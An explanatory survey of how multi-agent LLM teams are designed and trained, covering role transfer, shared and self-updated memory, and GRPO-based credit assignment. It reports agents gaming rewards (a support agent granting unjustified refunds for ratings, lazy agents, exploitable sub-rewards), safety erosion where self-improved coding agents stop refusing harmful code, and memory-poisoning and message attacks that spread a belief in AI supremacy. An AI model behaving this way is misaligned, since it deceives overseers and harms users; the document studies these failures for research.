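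The team designed for the commonsense questions, which all had true-or-false answers, kept answering "true" or "false" when other questions called for something else. Topological overfitting is So and colleagues' term for this kind of failure. They also cite the legal team as an example, since its accuracy dropped from 63.5% on legal questions to an average of 55.8% on the other five subjects. But the teams designed for those five subjects averaged only 56.3% on them, barely better than the legal team, so the drop mostly reflects harder questions.

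Designing a team on a mixture of subjects worked well here, but not with the other model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. With that model, AgentDropout's mixed-subject design scored 12.7% on commonsense questions, compared with 63.0% for the design made specifically for those questions.

So and colleagues also looked at how the teams reached their answers, including correct ones. When teams moved to a new subject, an agent whose role was to extract legal text tried to calculate the efficiency of an engine, and a "validator" ignored the answer it was supposed to check and solved the problem again. The researchers call it illusory coordination when accuracy is high but agents ignore their roles or each other's messages. They measured this in two ways:

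Role alignment = S₁ × (1 − S₂)

Connection significance = Σ αs

S₁ measures how similar an agent's output is to its role description, and S₂ measures how similar it is to the other agents' outputs. The second formula sums over the messages an agent receives. The weight α is larger when the agent's output resembles the message, and s is +1 if a language model judges the message useful and −1 if not. A negative total means the agent's output resembled unhelpful messages more than useful ones.

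When the legal team answered science questions, role alignment fell to 22% of its value on legal questions. Connection significance changed from positive to negative and roughly doubled in magnitude. Yet the legal team scored higher than the team designed for science. From this, So and colleagues conclude that the individual models were strong enough to answer without the intended teamwork.

That is plausible, but the two measures don't prove it. A legal role description and a physics solution use different words, so role alignment would fall even if the agent did something useful. Both measures were nearly unrelated to accuracy, which could mean that teams can be accurate despite poor teamwork, or that the measures don't capture what matters. A more direct check would be to compare the teams with one model working alone, but the transfer tables don't include that score.

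Swapping parts of the designs shows more clearly that the agents' roles affected the results, even if the agents didn't always follow them. Replacing a team's roles with those from another subject lowered accuracy by 13.0 points on average, while replacing its connections lowered it by only 1.2. Connections mattered most for questions that required facts from several documents, where replacing them lowered accuracy by 5.4 points.

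A redesign can also have side effects that its score doesn't measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used AFlow to improve a coding team over 20 rounds. The new design made three independent attempts and chose the best. The refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step favoured detailed answers, so it chose a working malicious program over a harmless simulation.

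### How an agent learns the wrong lesson

Shao and colleagues call the harmful changes that arise when agents improve themselves "misevolution". A simulated customer-service agent kept a record of its conversations and their ratings. It behaved safely for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Its safety had collapsed by the test at round 60. Another agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, collected strategies from ordinary programming tasks for three rounds. With these strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%.

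Repeatedly rewriting lessons can make them worse, even when the experience behind them is sound. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles that it could already solve without memory. When the model updated its lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. When it wrote lessons from all the puzzles at once, its accuracy stayed at 100%. During repeated rewriting, the models merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied.

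More recent models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Zhang and colleagues let coding agents manage their own memory over 400 steps. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58% with it, then fell to 48%.

An agent with memory can fail for reasons unrelated to its memory. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that agents had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language-model judge traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent followed. The item was wrong in 70 of these cases. In most of the others, it was valid, but the agent misused it or applied it to the wrong task. The judge found no link to memory in the other 171 failures.

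A bad rule that an agent has learned can come back after someone deletes it. If the harness saved a record of a run in which the agent followed the rule, a model may later read that record and write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction. They found patterns consistent with it, but these associations don't prove that the old rule caused the new one. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a shorter cycle, in which an agent retrieves a faulty run as an example, repeats the error and stores the new run as well.

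### When several agents share a memory

When agents share a memory store, one agent's mistake can mislead another. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, ran teams of six agents for six rounds. The agents read documents about invented facts, some of them false, and proposed claims for a common store. A separate agent that could read only the store then answered a question. When the store held one false claim and no competing true claim, this agent repeated the false claim in 97–99% of cases. When the store also held a competing true claim, it gave the false answer alone in 15% of cases.

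The harder problem is deciding what to admit. A filter that counts supporters treats two agents that copied the same source as independent support. Li and colleagues tested a filter that required independent sources, which rejected word-for-word copies but usually let reworded ones through. A filter that accepted only authoritative types of source did best overall, and the final agent gave false answers in only 6–9% of cases. But when the researchers labelled a reworded false copy as an official document, that figure rose to 70%. Even perfect knowledge of who had copied whom wasn't enough, because an independent source can also be wrong.

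The agents mostly repeated what they read in the store. When the researchers stopped agents based on Claude Opus 5 from reading it, the agents proposed 2.2 claims per run instead of 8.3. The number of false claims that entered the store hardly changed, falling from 28 to 27 across all 60 runs. Repetition therefore added apparent agreement but almost no new errors. However, these teams admitted every claim, so the experiment doesn't show whether repetition would help a false claim pass a filter that counts votes.

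Agents can pick up habits as well as facts from a memory store. Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, filled a store with answers chosen by a grader that favored long ones. A later agent based on an older DeepSeek model picked up the preference, even though its own grader did not favor long answers. A newer DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not pick it up, and a preference for citing authorities never spread in 15 controlled runs. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites this work as showing that no level of contamination is safe. That claim is too broad, because the effect appeared in only one of the three models.

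Deliberate attacks can use the same route. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) optimised messages to spread an idea through a team of six coding agents that could each save notes for later. Gemini 3 Flash agents adopted a belief in AI supremacy and wrote it into their memory files, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents did not. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more widely. A short warning in the system prompt stopped nearly all the spread.

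### Compared with training the weights

Written lessons are cheap and quick to add, and they work with closed models, whose weights a developer can't change. LangMARL, for example, needs only the ability to call a model. *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) takes the slower approach of training the model. Its agents can ask a human expert for help. GRPO trains them to decide when to ask, and further training on the expert's answers builds those answers into the weights.

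Written lessons are also easier to undo, at least all at once. Deleting the whole memory restores the original agent exactly, because its weights never changed. A developer can also reverse changes to weights by loading a saved copy, but either method erases everything useful the agent has learned since. Removing one bad lesson is harder. In memory, someone has to find every record that the lesson influenced. Weights have no separate entry to delete, and corrective training may achieve little. When Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained model extra safety training, its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training. Reminding the Qwen3 coding agent to treat memories as references rather than rules also brought only a partial recovery, raising its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%.

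Errors in written lessons can be hard to spot, even though people can read the lessons. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted distorted facts in an agent's memory. The agent quoted the altered record in 97% of its wrong answers, and a model checking for errors without feedback found nothing wrong in two thirds of cases. A false record looks like good evidence for the false answer. Linking each lesson to the run that produced it helps, because a reader can then check the lesson against the run.

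Neither route guarantees that the next update will be an improvement, and edits to text lack even the limited guarantee that small weight updates have in theory. LangMARL's "gradient" is a written suggestion, not a derivative, so proofs about gradient methods don't apply to it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou use a formula to decide how to use past runs. They adapted it from an algorithm with a proven limit on regret, but they note that the limit doesn't hold in their setting. Developers can test each edit before keeping it, as GEPA does, but the test has to cover everything they care about. AFlow tested its designs only on coding, so it kept one that rarely refused harmful requests.

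## Training a team's weights on a shared reward

Training a team's weights requires a rule that turns scores into small changes in the probability of each reply. Most methods for language-model teams adapt GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method for training one agent.

### GRPO for one agent

Suppose a model with policy π reads a prompt x, writes a reply y and earns a reward R(y). Training should raise J, the model's average reward. The slope of J with respect to the weights is

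∇J = E[R(y) ∇log π(y | x)]

Here ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make reply y more likely. The formula pushes every reply up in proportion to its reward, so with rewards between 0 and 1 it never pushes a bad reply down directly. Subtracting a baseline b fixes this:

∇J = E[(R(y) − b) ∇log π(y | x)]

The baseline doesn't change the average slope as long as it doesn't depend on the reply y. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so the directions that raise them cancel out on average. But a good baseline makes each update much less noisy. The natural choice is the model's average reward on that prompt.

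An older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network to estimate this usual reward. GRPO instead samples K replies to the same prompt and uses their mean. It then divides by a measure of spread, normally the standard deviation, to get each reply's advantage:

A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose four attempts at a problem earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation.

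| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 | More likely |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Less likely |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Less likely |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 | More likely |

If only the first attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been 1.73 and the others' −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all four had succeeded or all had failed, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group.

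A last step keeps the updates small. If ρ is a reply's new probability divided by its old one, training maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, training stops pushing attempt 1 up once it is 20% more likely than before, and stops pushing attempt 2 down once it is 20% less likely.

### Why a team's attempts are hard to compare

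GRPO's comparison is fair because all the replies answer the same prompt. In a team, the prompts soon differ. Suppose the writer and tester from the earlier example attempt one task four times. The writer reads the same brief in turn 1 of every attempt, but its turn 2 prompt also contains its own draft and the tester's results, which differ between attempts.

| Attempt | First draft | Usual final reward after such a draft | Actual final reward | Compared with the group mean (0.55) | Compared with the usual reward |
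|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.45 | +0.2 |
| 2 | Good | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.05 | −0.2 |
| 3 | Poor | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.05 | +0.2 |
| 4 | Poor | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.45 | −0.2 |

GRPO would make the writer's repair in attempt 3 less likely, even though the writer repaired a poor draft better than usual. It would make the repair in attempt 2 slightly more likely, even though the writer wasted a good draft. *MAS-OPD* (2026), which uses ordinary GRPO as a baseline for training teams, describes the same mismatch between attempts whose earlier exchanges have diverged.

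Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, say that this biases the advantages. Strictly, subtracting the group mean does not bias the direction of the average update, because the rewards of the other attempts don't depend on what the writer does in this one. The errors in the table would average out over enough groups. Dividing by the standard deviation can distort the update, but this can happen even with one agent. The main harm is noise, which can make training counterproductive with the small groups that developers' budgets allow.

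Replies from different roles are even less comparable, especially if each role has its own reward. Suppose the writer's four replies earn 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the tester's earn 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. If a trainer puts all eight in one group, the mean is 0.65, so every reply from the writer has a positive advantage and every reply from the tester a negative one. The tester's best reply gets an advantage of −0.58, but it would get +1.41 if the group held only the tester's replies.

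### What each design compares

MAGRPO (Multi-Agent Group Relative Policy Optimization) is the most direct extension. In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) treat the team as a Dec-POMDP and train it on multi-turn writing and coding tasks. As Amato explains, the method adds up the observed rewards that followed each reply and subtracts a baseline from a group of sampled responses. Using the team's joint reward avoids the need to design one for each agent. Liu and colleagues report that training led to high-quality responses and efficient cooperation, but credit assignment remains a problem, since an agent may be rewarded for a teammate's work while doing little itself.

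Dr. MAS normalises each agent's rewards using that agent's own mean and standard deviation, as in the second calculation for the tester. This solves the problem of different scales, but two replies by the same agent may still follow very different histories. M-GRPO applies the idea to hierarchical teams. Zhang classes it as a hierarchical decomposition of GRPO, in which the main agent and the agents below it each have their own comparisons.

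AT-GRPO, the method of Zhao and colleagues, makes the prompts identical again by changing how the team gathers its attempts:

1. At each turn, the acting agent writes K replies to exactly the same prompt.
2. The system scores all K replies at once and computes their advantages within that group.
3. It carries out the reply with the highest score and discards the others, keeping them only as training data.
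4. The next agent sees the result and writes K replies of its own.

With two agents, four turns and K = 4, this takes 32 replies, the same number as four complete attempts by the team. But each reply now belongs to a group of four with the same prompt, whereas without branching every reply after the first turn would be in a group of one.

The drawback of Zhao and colleagues' method is that every reply needs an immediate score. The score adds a team reward to a local reward for each role. In coding, the team reward is the share of hidden tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward is its own program's pass rate, and the tester's is the share of its tests that a known correct solution passes. These rewards don't count effects that appear only later. The tester could also get a full local reward for tests so easy that they catch no errors. Because training always continues from the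 best of four replies, the agents train on better histories than they will see in use, when no known answer is available to score the replies.

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trains debating agents with a multi-agent form of PPO rather than GRPO, so it compares each reply with a network's estimate of the usual reward from that point in the debate. A good estimate corresponds to the last column of the table above.

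| Design | Baseline for a reply | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MAGRPO | A group of sampled responses with a joint reward | Later turns may follow different histories |
| Dr. MAS | The same agent's other replies | The same agent may have faced different histories |
| M-GRPO | Replies at the same level of the hierarchy | Tasks at one level may differ in difficulty |
| AT-GRPO | Other replies to the identical prompt | Every reply needs a score straight away |
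| MAPoRL | A learned estimate for that history | The estimate may be wrong |

### Central information in training, separate action in use

A trainer can use information that the agents will not have later, such as every agent's context, the hidden tests and the final score. Each agent still chooses its replies from its own context alone. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution, and *History Matters* places MAGRPO in this tradition. After training, the agents can run in parallel or on different computers without a central controller.

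Developers can use the central information to compute a better baseline. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* argues that methods which wait for the actual total reward, as MAGRPO does, have noisy updates and therefore need more samples. It proposes adding a critic, a model that estimates the future reward. A critic with access to the whole team's history could learn that a poor draft usually leads to a reward of 0.3. Developers discard the critic after training, so the writer never needs access to that history. In another method that Amato describes, a frozen language model reads the full record of an episode and gives each agent a numerical credit for every step, again only during training.

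The developer must also choose between one shared policy, trained on the replies of every role, and separate policies, each trained only on its own role's replies. With separate policies, the writer can specialise without affecting the tester, but neither learns from the other's data, and the developer has to store and run two models. This choice does not depend on how replies are grouped for comparison. For example, AT-GRPO can form a separate group for each role and still use all the groups to train one shared model.

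### Learning to use a partner's answer

Park and colleagues chose debate because agents without special training often gain little from talking to each other. Each agent first answers alone, then reads the others' answers and revises its own. The majority answer becomes the final answer. A separately trained verifier estimates the probability that an answer is correct.

An agent's reward is a weighted average of the verifier's score for its own answer and the scores for all agents' later answers. If its answer scores 0.2, the team's next answers average 0.8, and both parts have equal weight, its reward is 0.5. The later scores count because an answer that was probably wrong may still have contained a useful step, though the others might equally have found the solution without it. These rewards differ between agents, so the debate is only approximately a Dec-POMDP.

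Park and colleagues also give a reason to train partners together. In a small game of the kind they analyse, a hard question takes two rounds, and both agents must offer a partial idea in round 1 to be sure of solving it in round 2. A partial idea earns 0.3 in round 1, a conventional answer earns 0.6, and a solution earns 1. If the partner offers an idea with probability p, contributing earns 0.3 + p + 0.6(1 − p) over the two rounds, and working alone earns 1.2. Contributing is better only if p is above 0.75, so an agent trained with a fixed partner that contributes 60% of the time will learn to work alone. If both agents are learning, each can make contributing worthwhile for the other. In simulations with 10 and 20 rounds, Park and colleagues found much more collaboration when both agents optimised their policies than when one faced a fixed partner.

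Their main experiments used Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on judging whether one statement follows from another (ANLI). Two agents trained over three turns, and the tests used three agents. To see whether the skill carried over, the researchers also trained on one subject and tested on the other:

| Test | Agents | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
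| GSM8K | Untrained | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
| GSM8K | Trained on ANLI | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| ANLI | Untrained | 48.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| ANLI | Trained on GSM8K | 48.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

The scores in turn 1 are equal because training began with turn 2. When the models answered alone, training made almost no difference to their accuracy on GSM8K (60.9% before, 60.4% or 61.1% after). Both results suggest that the agents had learned how to use other answers and had not become better at mathematics. When the researchers instead trained the model to copy the best tenth of 12,800 recorded debates, its accuracy in turn 3 fell to 52.5%.

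Extra rewards for persuading others or for changing a wrong answer brought only modest improvements. All the models in the study had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Park and colleagues note that larger ones may behave differently.

### How much AT-GRPO added

Zhao and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3 on puzzles, route planning, coding and mathematics. They used baselines that separate the effects of several changes that other papers often make at once. These are some of the results, in per cent, for the model with 8 billion parameters. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and in Plan-Path the model must find a route across a grid.

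| Task | One agent | One agent, GRPO | Untrained team | Team, GRPO | AT-GRPO, shared policy | AT-GRPO, separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 9.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path | 12.0 | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 22.8 | 25.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| CodeContests | 15.8 | 12.1 | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
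| OlympiadBench | 55.0 | 54.8 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

Sokoban gives the best evidence for AT-GRPO's new grouping, since ordinary GRPO reached only 30% there. On Plan-Path, ordinary GRPO did as well as AT-GRPO. Ordinary GRPO made the team worse on the four coding and mathematics tests in the table. AT-GRPO avoided this, but on two of those tests it barely improved on the untrained team.

Comparing a trained team with a single agent overstates the effect of team training. Over three coding tests, AT-GRPO with separate policies scored an average of 7.6 points more than a single agent trained with GRPO. The untrained team was already 5.1 points ahead of that agent, so team training added 2.6 points (figures are rounded). In mathematics, the team also had a member that could run code, while the single agent could only reason. Letting a single agent revise its answer over several turns did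 not help, so extra turns alone don't explain the team's lead.

In an experiment with the smaller model on Plan-Path, Zhao and colleagues trained the two roles separately, as single agents, and then combined them into a team, which scored 16%. Training them as a team raised the score to 96%. When the researchers swapped the two sets of weights, so that each model did the other's job, the score fell to 6%. The models had become too specialised to replace each other.

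Separate policies were usually better for coding, where writing programs and writing tests are different skills, and led by 1.0 to 3.1 points with the smaller model. The results for mathematics were less clear. The smaller model scored 39.6% on OlympiadBench with a shared policy and 35.2% with separate ones, perhaps because both roles involved reasoning and benefited from the same data. The larger model showed no such difference. These results, like the nearly even split that Liao and colleagues found, don't show that either arrangement is generally better.

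Zhao and colleagues also report a higher GSM8K score than MAPoRL with the same base model, 88.7% against 81.0%. However, their untrained team already scored 84.4% because it combined reasoning with tools, so the comparison is weak evidence of which training method is better.

### Training only the orchestrator

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a simpler way to assign credit in a large team. Its method, parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL), trains an orchestrator that has one tool for creating sub-agents and another for giving them tasks. The sub-agents are copies of earlier versions of the model, with their weights frozen. Training treats what they return as an observation, like the result of a web search.

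Freezing the sub-agents leaves the orchestrator as the only learner, which largely removes the problem of non-stationarity. It also means that no sub-agent can receive credit or blame for another agent's work. The Kimi Team gives this second effect as its reason for freezing them, because a right answer may include bad work by a sub-agent and a wrong answer may include good work. The drawback is that sub-agents can't learn to write reports that are easier for this orchestrator to use. For efficiency, the team first trained the orchestrator with small sub-agents and later switched to larger ones.

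The update resembles GRPO. The trainer samples several attempts at a problem and subtracts their mean reward, though it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. An attempt's reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

- r_perf measures the quality of the final result.
- r_parallel rewards creating sub-agents. It is meant to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator falls back on having a single agent do everything.
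- r_finish rewards the share of subtasks that sub-agents complete. It is meant to prevent "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator creates many sub-agents with no sensible division of work just to collect the second reward.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, so by the end only the result counts toward the reward. This seems a reasonable safeguard, because an orchestrator could also exploit r_finish by handing out trivial subtasks.

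The Kimi Team also limits how long an attempt may take, measured in critical steps. At each stage, it adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent:

Critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + largest number of steps by any sub-agent)

Suppose an orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps, and one more step to combine their results. That makes 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 critical steps. Dividing the same work into 17, 17 and 18 steps reduces the number to 20, although the agents still take 54 steps altogether. The measure favors an even division of work but doesn't count the total number of steps, so a fourth sub-agent that took 15 useless steps would not increase it.

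The training tasks involved broad searches, long documents or many downloads, and a single agent would struggle to finish them within its limit. The prompts did not tell the orchestrator to work in parallel. Both accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose during training.

| Test | K2.5 as one agent | K2.5 with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web research) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
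| The company's own tests | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the team of agents also reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times as fast. These comparisons combine the effects of training and of using more agents, each with its own context. On BrowseComp, for instance, each sub-agent could take up to 100 steps. A single K2.5 agent that cleared its history whenever its context filled up scored 74.9, which reduces the full system's advantage from 17.8 points to 3.5. Isolating the effect of PARL would require comparing the trained orchestrator with an untrained one that had the same tools.

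Moonshot AI used the same method for K2.6, released in April 2026. Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* describes frozen sub-agents and the same three kinds of reward, with up to 4,000 steps per task. It reports that BrowseComp scores rose from 15.9% with one agent to 33.3% with many, with about 40% fewer critical steps. Both scores are far below K2.5's, and Moonshot AI doesn't explain why, so the scores can't show whether the newer orchestrator is better.

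An outside test suggests that K2.5 learned to use many agents at once, but not always to good effect. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin et al., 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems, all with the same pool of sub-agents. K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at the same time, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved more time with fewer. K2.5's average accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 50.5% for GPT-5.4, and it came second to last on a version of WideSearch. It did comparatively well at finding the causes of software failures and at a treasure hunt. The way K2.5 learned to use sub-agents may not suit SwarmBench's conditions, which are very different from those of its training. The benchmark forbids the orchestrator to use tools for the task itself and gives it sub-agents based on other models.

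### Paying agents for useful information

All of these rewards depend mainly on answers or completed work, so an agent that passes on a decisive fact gets no special credit for it if a teammate then makes a mistake. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) presents CoSIR, a method that tries to reward the message itself.

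Their agents have to choose the best of four options, each rated poor (−1), average (0) or good (+1) on five attributes. The best option has the highest total. Each of two to four agents sees only part of the table. Since the table has a limited number of possible completions, a program can calculate exactly how probable each option is, given what an agent knows. The team's surprisal is

Φ = −Σ log₂ P(correct option | what agent i knows)

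where the sum runs over the agents. A message is worth the amount by which it lowers Φ. Suppose agent 1 reports a rating that raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two teammates. Each teammate's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the message is worth 2 bits. If the agent repeats it, the second message is worth nothing, and a small charge for every statement makes repetition a loss.

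A question has no value of this kind until someone answers it, so CoSIR calculates what a truthful answer would be worth and rewards the agent for asking. It also rewards agents separately for their private answers, which encourages them to use what they hear.

An agent could try to exploit the measure by inventing a rating that happens to favour the correct option, so statements earn a positive reward only if they are true and the agent has evidence for them. Inventions carry a penalty. Honest statements never earn a negative information reward, even if they temporarily mislead, because agents would otherwise learn to hide the best option's weak points.

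Like AT-GRPO, CoSIR samples several replies to the same prompt, but it picks one at random to continue the discussion. The agents therefore train on ordinary histories as well as the best ones. A single policy plays every role.

After training on the tables, the researchers tested three small models on seven other tasks, such as combining facts from separate documents. They compared CoSIR with training in the same environment on the team's final result alone. The table gives the average score over the seven tasks:

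| Model | Before training | Final result only | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

CoSIR improved every model on every task, though some gains were smaller than the variation between runs. The gains can't be credited to the rewards for messages alone, because CoSIR also scores private answers and calculations, which the comparison method does not.

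The discussions changed in the intended direction. In one task, Qwen3-8B agents disclosed 74.3% of their private facts, up from 68.5%. Across the three models and three of the tasks, the share of conversations in which an agent ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%. Needless repetition did not fall, even though training penalized it. The main obstacle to wider use is that the program needs the whole table. In a real software project, nobody can list every possible state and calculate how much a message narrowed them down.

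### When a team should need less data

Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform*, ask how many scored examples a learner needs to come within ε of the best possible average reward. They compare one agent that writes a whole answer with K agents that each write one part. Let d be the number of adjustable dimensions in the single agent's training and dᵢ the number for agent i. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the amounts of data that are enough in their proofs are:

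- one agent: d/ε²
- a team with independent parts: (largest dᵢ)/ε²
- a team whose parts depend on earlier parts: K²(d₁ + … + d_K)/ε²

When the parts are independent, the agents can all learn from the same examples, so the hardest part determines how much data they need. Four agents, each with a quarter of a single agent's dimensions, would need a quarter of its data. When each part depends on the ones before it, early errors carry into later parts, and the same four agents would need 16 times as much data as the single agent. They would need the same amount only if their dimensions added up to one sixteenth of the single agent's.

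If a developer treats dependent parts as independent, and the largest resulting error in the reward is α, the ε² for independent parts becomes (ε − 2α)². If ε is 0.1 and α is 0.03, the team needs about six times as much data as it would without the error. If α is 0.05 or more, the theorem offers no guarantee.

Su and Wu tested the idea on artificial data and on GSM8K with a small Qwen model. The team needed fewer examples than a single agent when the task consisted of several unrelated questions, but more when one part was to think about a question and the next was to solve it. Adding agents widened the gap in both cases.

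The formulas are upper limits on the data needed, and a team could need much less than its limit, so the ratio of the formulas is not the ratio of what the two approaches actually need. The proofs also assume that the examples come from a fixed distribution, whereas agents that train by interacting keep changing the histories they learn from. Finally, the proofs assume that the team's reward is an average of separate scores for the parts, which isn't true when the whole project gets a single pass or fail.

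On Sokoban, the AT-GRPO team reached 98% and the single agent 14%, although the theory would make the team's prospects look poor. The team's two roles depend on each other, and with separate policies they have twice as many weights as one agent, so the team's limit is about eight times as high. The result does not contradict the theorem, since the team also had a member that could run tools. It suggests that the number of examples often matters less than whether dividing the work lets the agents do something that one alone could not.

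## What goes wrong when a team is trained on one reward

A team can benefit from dividing its work only if its agents keep doing so. A single reward for the final answer gives them little reason to, because every agent receives the reward whether or not it contributed.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in ReMA, a two-agent system for mathematics. A planner decides what to do next and a reasoner carries out the steps, taking turns until the planner ends the exchange. Both have the same weights and differ only in their system prompts. ReMA's training method, a multi-turn form of GRPO, gives every turn of an attempt the same credit.

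In one example, the task was to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The trained planner did the whole calculation in its first message, but it overlooked the second E and got 2,520 instead of 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. The reasoner replied with a blank message. The planner then ended the exchange, and the reasoner repeated 2,520 as the final answer. Zhang and colleagues use the term "lazy agent" for an agent that contributes as little as the reasoner did here.

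To measure each agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one message, left the rest of the context in place, and calculated the KL divergence between its predictions for the next message with and without the block. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

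| System, with a 7-billion-parameter model | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4 |
| Trained with ReMA, plus a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6 |
| Trained with the full remedy | 78.4 |

MATH500 has 500 problems, so the drop from 75.0 to 74.4 is three problems and could easily be chance. Across seven benchmarks, ReMA training raised the average score from 50.2 to 52.0, but the team still did worse than a single agent trained with GRPO, which averaged 55.1. The influence measurements are stronger evidence of laziness than the scores are, although an influential message isn't necessarily useful, since a confident mistake can greatly change the next message.

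### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace laziness partly to a detail of the training objective. It divides the credit for each turn by the number of turns in the attempt, to stop long attempts from dominating the update. Suppose two different first replies to the same prompt lead to exchanges of two and four turns:

| Exchange | Advantage | Push on each turn | Push without the division |
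|---|---|---|---|
| Two turns, right answer | +1 | +0.50 | +1 |
| Four turns, right answer | +1 | +0.25 | +1 |
| Two turns, wrong answer | −1 | −0.50 | −1 |
| Four turns, wrong answer | −1 | −0.25 | −1 |

When both exchanges succeed, training reinforces the first reply in the short exchange twice as strongly as the first reply in the long one. In general, if the exchanges have S and L turns, the short one gets the larger update unless the long one's update was at least L/S times as large before each was divided by its number of turns. Blank and copied replies were associated with shorter exchanges in the first 20 training steps, so they could benefit from this bias.

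Zhang and colleagues also state that training penalises a short failure less than a long one, but the last two rows show that their formula implies the opposite, which weakens the argument. If the two first replies are the only ones in the group and succeed equally often, the pushes cancel out on average because GRPO's advantages sum to zero.

The division can still do harm when both replies are better than the group's average. Suppose the reply that leads to two turns has an average advantage of 0.6, and the one that leads to four turns has 0.8. Dividing by the number of turns gives pushes of 0.3 and 0.2, so training at first favours the short exchange even though it succeeds less often. The division therefore plausibly contributes to laziness, but the theorem doesn't show that it is the main cause.

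### Rewarding influence and fresh starts

The remedy, called Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds two signals to each step's advantage, each with a weight of 0.1.

The first signal rewards influence. The trainer removes a message from the history and checks how much less probable the next message becomes. It then averages this result over messages with nearly the same meaning in other attempts, which makes the estimate depend less on wording and avoids generating extra continuations. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would reward messages for having little influence. This is presumably a slip.)

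More interaction can leave the reasoner stuck on its own early mistakes, so the second signal trains it to write a marker that means "discard my earlier replies and start again". To score a restart, the trainer hides those earlier replies and checks how the probability of the final answer changes. The restart earns +1 if a right answer becomes more probable or a wrong answer becomes less probable, and −1 in the opposite cases.

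With all three changes, the team's average over the seven benchmarks rose from 52.0 to 58.4, above the single agent's 55.1. With models of 3 and 14 billion parameters, the team also beat the single agent. Training also became more stable. With the 7-billion-parameter model, ReMA's reward collapsed to zero after 150 steps, while Dr. MAMR's did not.

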